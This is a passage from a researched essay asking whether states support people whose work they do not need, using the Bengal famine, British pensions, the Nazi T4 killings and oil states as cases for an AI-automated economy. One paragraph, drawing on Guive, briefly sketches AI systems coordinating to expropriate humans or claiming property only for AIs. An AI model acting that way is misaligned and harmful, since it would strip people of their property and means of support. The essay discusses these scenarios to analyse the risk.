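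Whether Bengal had enough food is still in dispute. The Famine Inquiry Commission thought the province was about three weeks short of a year's supply, and explained why this was worse than it sounds. If half the population grew its own rice and kept a full 52 weeks' worth, a 49-week supply would leave only 46 weeks' worth for the other half. Even so, the commission believed firm control of prices and supplies could have prevented most of the deaths. Sen went further and argued there had been enough food for everyone. In his account, wartime conditions set off speculation, which turned a small shortfall into a disastrous drop in the rice on the market.

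Ó Gráda thinks the hoards were largely imaginary. In August 1943 some 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighboring Howrah for hidden rice and found little. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. If traders had been holding large stocks, prices should also have fallen further when a good harvest came in and they had to sell. He concludes that food was short and that the war cabinet in London knew it but would not divert enough ships to bring more. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, pleaded for grain in July and was offered a small part of what he wanted. He wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right, from the point of view of the war, to think starving Bengalis mattered less than starving Greeks, but that this view ignored Britain's sense of responsibility for its empire.

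The evidence against large hoards is persuasive, but Sen's theory does not depend on them, because entitlements explain who goes without food even in a real shortage. Ó Gráda's own figures support this. Harvests fell most in the west of Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths occurred in the east, where people normally had to buy in some of their rice and where black-market prices rose most.

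Daveshap's claim that Britain had other priorities is therefore close to Ó Gráda's conclusion. But daveshap adds that the British wrote off the deaths as a temporary labor shortage, which would make sense only if the dead had been workers, as many were. Deaths peaked in December 1943, when farmers brought in a bumper crop and needed workers to harvest it. A lack of economic value can't by itself explain why farm laborers died. They could not afford rice, and they had no influence over the officials who allocated it. Being needed for the December harvest did not get them food in August, whereas the government needed Calcutta's workers every day.

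### Rules, votes and newspapers

British India already had rules for preventing such a disaster. The colonial government drew up the Famine Codes in the 1880s, after a famine killed several million people in 1876–78. The codes listed warning signs for district officers to look for, set out when to open public works that paid a subsistence wage, and provided for people who could not work. Villagers had no vote with which to demand this help. The government may have acted partly from a sense of duty and partly because mass starvation undermined its claim to be fit to rule.

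Severe famines still occurred under the codes in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, and the second killed about a million people. India then went more than forty years without a great famine, and the Famine Inquiry Commission credits "effective measures" with containing the smaller ones. Better weather may also have helped. The essay *Can Africa Conquer Famine?* describes the codes and the manuals that replaced them as a sophisticated system of prevention, and reports that similar systems worked in Botswana and Cape Verde.

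The Bengal government never declared a famine in 1943. According to Ó Gráda, H. S. Suhrawardy, the minister in charge of food, could not apply the famine codes because he lacked the grain for the rations they prescribed. The Famine Inquiry Commission also blamed an official policy of denying that there was a shortage, which delayed relief until August. A rule that requires officials to feed people gives little protection if the same officials decide when it applies.

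Independent India did better in Maharashtra, where drought ruined harvests in the early 1970s. The state government opened public works on a huge scale, and the wages let people who had lost their farm income buy food. The World Peace Foundation counts 1973 as a famine, but it was not on the scale of Bengal's. By then the people in need could vote, and newspapers could report on them.

Sen came to believe that the combination of elections and a free press was decisive, and that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Leaders who must face voters have a strong reason not to let them starve, and a free press makes starvation hard to hide. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, whose work Ó Gráda cites, found that Indian states gave more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and elections held politicians to account. Bengal in 1943 also had elected ministers,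 but wartime censorship restricted what newspapers could print. The *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language paper, repeated the official line for months before it published photographs of the starving in August.

Recent research supports a weaker version of Sen's claim. In *Hunger rises as food aid falls*, Gamso studied 110 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that sharp cuts in food aid led to more hunger in autocracies but not in democracies. He measured undernourishment, which is much more common than famine. In *Famine in the Dark*, Alex de Waal compared famines with scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Among the countries he examined most closely, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except one in southern Sudan in 1988. War and poverty can cause both censorship and hunger, so this pattern does not prove that a free press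 kept death tolls lower.

Votes do not protect everyone from famine. India had a free press and elections when famine struck Bihar in 1966–67. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, whose argument de Waal summarizes, attribute the government's inaction to the small number of people affected and their low political weight. In their paper *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2007), they accept that governments can prevent famine deaths and ask why some let them happen. De Waal finds that when famine strikes a country with an above-average score, it is nearly always because the state has collapsed, the state lacks the means to act, or the victims belong to a targeted minority. He counts Tigray in Ethiopia and "Israel's targeting of Gaza" as cases of a targeted minority.

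A UN-backed panel declared a famine in Gaza in August 2025 (The Irish Times, *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza*, 2025). Gazans cannot vote in Israeli elections, so an Israeli government does not risk losing their votes by letting them go hungry. Bengal's villagers had no vote in British elections either, and the war cabinet in London controlled the ships.

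## Pensions, disability support and states that do not need their citizens' work

Pensions and disability benefits are a longer test than a famine of whether people in power will provide for others, because a famine may last months, while taxpayers may support someone for decades and get no work in return. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because those states depend on them. One reader asked why, then, modern economies already support so many people who produce nothing.

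### Why nobody robs the retired

Robin Hanson compares people in an automated economy to retirees. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), he explains why younger people don't overpower the retired and divide up their savings, though they could. He thinks affection is only part of the reason. Robbing a whole group takes a lot of organizing, and once people had done it to one group they could do it more easily to another, so everyone would fear being next. Retirees also live among everyone else, so they would hear about the plan early and fight back or suggest a different victim.

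*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay by a partly persuaded skeptic, starts from the objection that a stronger party gains by seizing property if its value, minus the cost of seizing it, is more than the owner would have produced with it. Suppose a plot of land is worth $100, seizing it costs $30, and the owner would use it to produce $80 worth of goods that the stronger party wants. Seizing the land yields $70, so leaving the owner alone is better. If the owner's labor becomes worthless, the $80 falls to zero and seizing the land is better. Hanson in effect replies that $30 is far too low, because if every other owner stops investing and starts hiring guards, taking the plot may cost more than it is worth.

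In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive applies this reasoning to Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, but Americans would then stop trusting property rights anywhere. Guive also lists conditions under which the protection would fail: one AI might become so powerful that it needed nobody's trust, many AIs might coordinate well enough to rob humans without fearing each other, or AIs might agree that only AIs can own things. The last possibility is a weakness in the comparison with retirees, because workers become retirees all the time, whereas everyone can see the line between humans and machines.

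Small risks could also add up. Hanson has written about "ems", software copies of human brains that would run about a thousand times faster than people. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If a hundred generations passed in one human year, the risk for that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied that he was offering "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

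Other critics say workers treat the old well because they expect to grow old and because they love their parents. Neither motive would help much if nobody's labor were needed. Power would then lie with the owners of the machines, who would not expect to need a pension, or with AI systems, which do not age. Human owners would still love their parents, but that would protect only people close to them.

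The fear of being the next to lose property does not depend on anyone's labor, so it could last as long as no single owner or AI system dominated the others. But it protects only people who own something. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, accepts that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Many retirees today also rely on public pensions, and a legislature can cut these pensions without making anyone fear for their savings.

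### Britain's first state pensions

Most of the people who drew Britain's first state pensions had no vote, little property and few years of work left. Under the *Old Age Pensions Act 1908*, claimants had to be at least seventy and to have been British subjects living in the United Kingdom for twenty years. Those with a yearly income of £21 or less received the full pension of 5 shillings a week, and those with more, up to a limit of £31 10s, received less. Claimants paid no contributions. Thane (2008) explains in *The Old Age Pensions Act, 1908* that ministers did not mean 5 shillings to be enough to live on, and that they chose an age of seventy, rather than the expected sixty-five, to save money.

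The Act tested character as well as income. It excluded people who had received poor relief since the start of 1908, people who had left prison within the past ten years, and people who had habitually failed to work as far as they were able. Claimants were exempt from the work test if they had paid into a friendly society (a mutual insurance club) for the ten years before they turned sixty, and officials hardly ever applied the test anyway. The exclusion of people who had received poor relief lapsed at the end of 1910, and by March 1911 there were more than a million pensioners. Foreigners, many of them Jewish refugees, remained excluded, much as parishes had once refused to support the poor of other parishes.

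The Treasury had set a limit of £7 million a year. In July 1908 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that pensions would cost about £6.5 million in 1909, a figure he called "highly conjectural" (Hansard, 1908). They cost £8.2 million, which went to an average of 660,000 pensioners (Hansard, 1910), or about 4s 9d a week each. Above all, officials had underestimated rural poverty in Ireland. Some Irish claimants may also have exaggerated their ages, which were hard to check because Ireland had registered births only since 1865. Sixty years after the famine, the Treasury was spending 10s 6d on pensions per head of Ireland's population, against 2s 11d in Great Britain.

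Women made up about 63% of the first pensioners, though they could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. In September 1909, 421,348 of 682,768 pensioners were women, or 62% (Hansard, 1909). Much of this majority reflects women's longer lives, since they were 59% of people over seventy in 1911. But the poverty of old women also shaped the scheme. Thane, in *The ‘scandal’ of women’s pensions in Britain*, writes that ministers rejected German-style insurance largely because most of the neediest old people were women, and few women could afford regular contributions.

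The women's relatives did have reasons to vote for pensions. The Poor Law obliged children to support their aging parents, so pensions saved some working men money. They also saved local taxpayers money, as the number of people over seventy on outdoor relief fell from 168,100 in 1906 to 9,500 in 1912. In the 1906 election, 59% of Liberal candidates and 81% of those from the new Labour party supported pensions, and Labour kept pressing for them afterward.

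Votes help explain why Britain's pensions law passed in 1908, after thirty years of debate, but they explain less well why ministers designed the pensions for the very poor. Germany's scheme of 1889 mainly covered better-paid men in industry, whose votes Otto von Bismarck wanted and whose security he thought would help the economy grow. British ministers studied that scheme and rejected it because it would miss the people in greatest need. Their most likely reason for putting those people first was a moral norm, although their budget left many people in their late sixties with nothing.

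### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poor men the vote to prevent revolution, and doubt that they acted out of conviction. Money alone would not have been enough, because the poor knew the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Voting rights are harder to take back, so they made the promise of future redistribution believable.

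To illustrate the model, suppose a revolt would be worth £40 to each poor person over ten years, after subtracting the damage it did. The elite can pay each of them at most £10 in any one year, and it pays only when revolt is possible. If revolt is possible every other year on average, each poor person can expect £10 now and about £5 in each of the next nine years, or £55 in all, so the poor do not revolt. If they can organize only once in ten years, each can expect £10 now and about £1 a year after that, or £19 in all. Revolt is then the better choice, and promises of more won't change their minds. If the elite gives them the vote and they use it to win £6 a year each, they get £60 and do not revolt, and the elite keeps more than it would have after a revolution.

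The model implies, oddly, that a weaker threat can lead to more lasting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Britain fits the model less well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed serious unrest, as the model predicts, but the farm laborers who had rioted got harsher poor relief instead of the vote.

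If machines could put down any revolt, an elite in this model would have no reason to make concessions. People who already had the vote would keep it only if taking it away would harm the elite for some other reason.

Votes may also matter less for social spending than they do in the model. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared policies in 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. They found that democracies did not redistribute more, although they had expected equal votes to have that effect. Democracies differed in making less use of policies that keep rivals out of public office. *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), by the same three economists, examined pensions using international data and case studies from South America and southern Europe. Pension policy varied with countries' economies and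 populations, but democracy in itself made little difference.

Later findings are more mixed. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of the economy but has no reliable effect on inequality. Spending totals also don't show who receives the money. A dictator may spend as much on pensions as an elected government does, but pay them mostly to soldiers and officials whose loyalty he needs. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin's results are good evidence that old people can receive support without having the vote, but weaker evidence that the support reaches people who are of no use to the ruler.

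### The Nazi murder of disabled people

The government of Nazi Germany calculated what it would save by killing people who could not support themselves. Institutions had to report on forms what work each patient could do. In 1940 and 1941, officials and doctors of Aktion T4, named after its address at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, selected patients from asylums and hospitals, and staff gassed them at six killing centers.

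After the war, American investigators found the program's statistics at Hartheim Castle in Austria, one of the six killing centers. The document records 70,273 killings up to the end of August 1941 and estimates that they would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or 12,600 for each person killed. Saving money was one motive, but Nazi doctors also wanted to remove people they considered hereditarily inferior, and the army wanted hospital beds.

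Families soon became suspicious. Some received letters blaming appendicitis for the death of a relative who no longer had an appendix. They complained to officials and tried to bring patients home. On August 3, 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, disabled soldiers, injured workers and everyone who grew old would be in danger. This is the fear of being next that Hanson describes. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang von Galen, but others feared losing the support of the region's Catholics during the war. On August 24, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients.

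Doctors and nurses went on murdering disabled children, and later adults too, by starving them or giving them overdoses. Estimates of the total number killed, including victims in occupied countries, run to 250,000 or more. Many of the men who had run the gas chambers went on to staff death camps in occupied Poland. Historians disagree about how much the protests achieved, because by August 1941 the program had already killed about 70,000 people, its planned total.

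The protests probably forced the regime to kill more slowly and in greater secrecy, because it needed the protesters to fight and work. Moral norms therefore restrained the regime partly because the people defending them were useful. Jews and Polish psychiatric patients, whom Germans also murdered, had far fewer relatives and friends whose anger worried the government. Professional ethics did not protect the patients either, since many of the killers were their own doctors.

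### Pensions and disability support today

Governments now spend a far larger share of the economy on people who do not work than England's parishes did, whose poor relief peaked at under 3%. In the early 2020s, members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, spent on average about 8% of GDP on public pensions and another 2% or so on disability, sickness and work injuries. Support for people with severe disabilities from birth is a better test of moral norms than pensions, since old people can vote and workers pay partly because they expect a pension in return. Many people with such disabilities will never do paid work, and they are too few to decide elections. They still receive support, though often at a low level.

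Governments are less generous to people they think could work. In July 2025 the United States passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which added a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. To qualify, many adults under 65 without young children will have to show that they spend 80 hours a month working, studying, training or volunteering. States must introduce the rule by January 2027 unless they obtain a delay. The law exempts people it counts as disabled or medically frail. The Congressional Budget Office expected the rule to leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034.

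Senior and Chadwick drew a similar line in 1834 between the able-bodied and everyone else. That distinction depends on healthy people being able to find something useful to do. If AI made most healthy people's labor worthless, legislators could drop the test, or keep it and blame people for not finding work that no longer existed. Volunteering might satisfy the American rule, but only for people who managed to document their hours.

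### States that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens' work very little. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a preview of governments that live on AI profits. They write that oil money lets rulers buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) go further in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free public health care and schooling, and many have government jobs.

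Norway is the usual counterexample. It has been a major oil producer since the 1970s and is still a democracy with generous benefits. The government saves its oil revenue in a fund worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% a year. But Norway was already a rich democracy when companies found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a large windfall, but not that they could do so if the state no longer needed their work.

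Larger comparisons disagree. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, covered 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), a reply by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed each country over time, using records that go back to 1800. It found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make governments more authoritarian. This method deals better with the possibility that oil countries were already different. However, foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, so the earlier decades provide little evidence about rulers who control the money themselves. Both studies also measured democracy, and a government can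 support people without letting them vote.

The Gulf monarchies support citizens whose work they mostly do not need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens receive public jobs, housing help and free services, while migrant workers are shut out of most of these benefits and usually have to leave if they lose their right to work there. If usefulness decided who got support, the migrants would be better protected than the citizens.

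Gulf rulers still need their citizens' acceptance, and they need some citizens as soldiers and police. Saudi Arabia's government could mostly do without its citizens' labor in 2011, but a revolt could have overthrown it. When uprisings spread through the Arab world early that year, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits.
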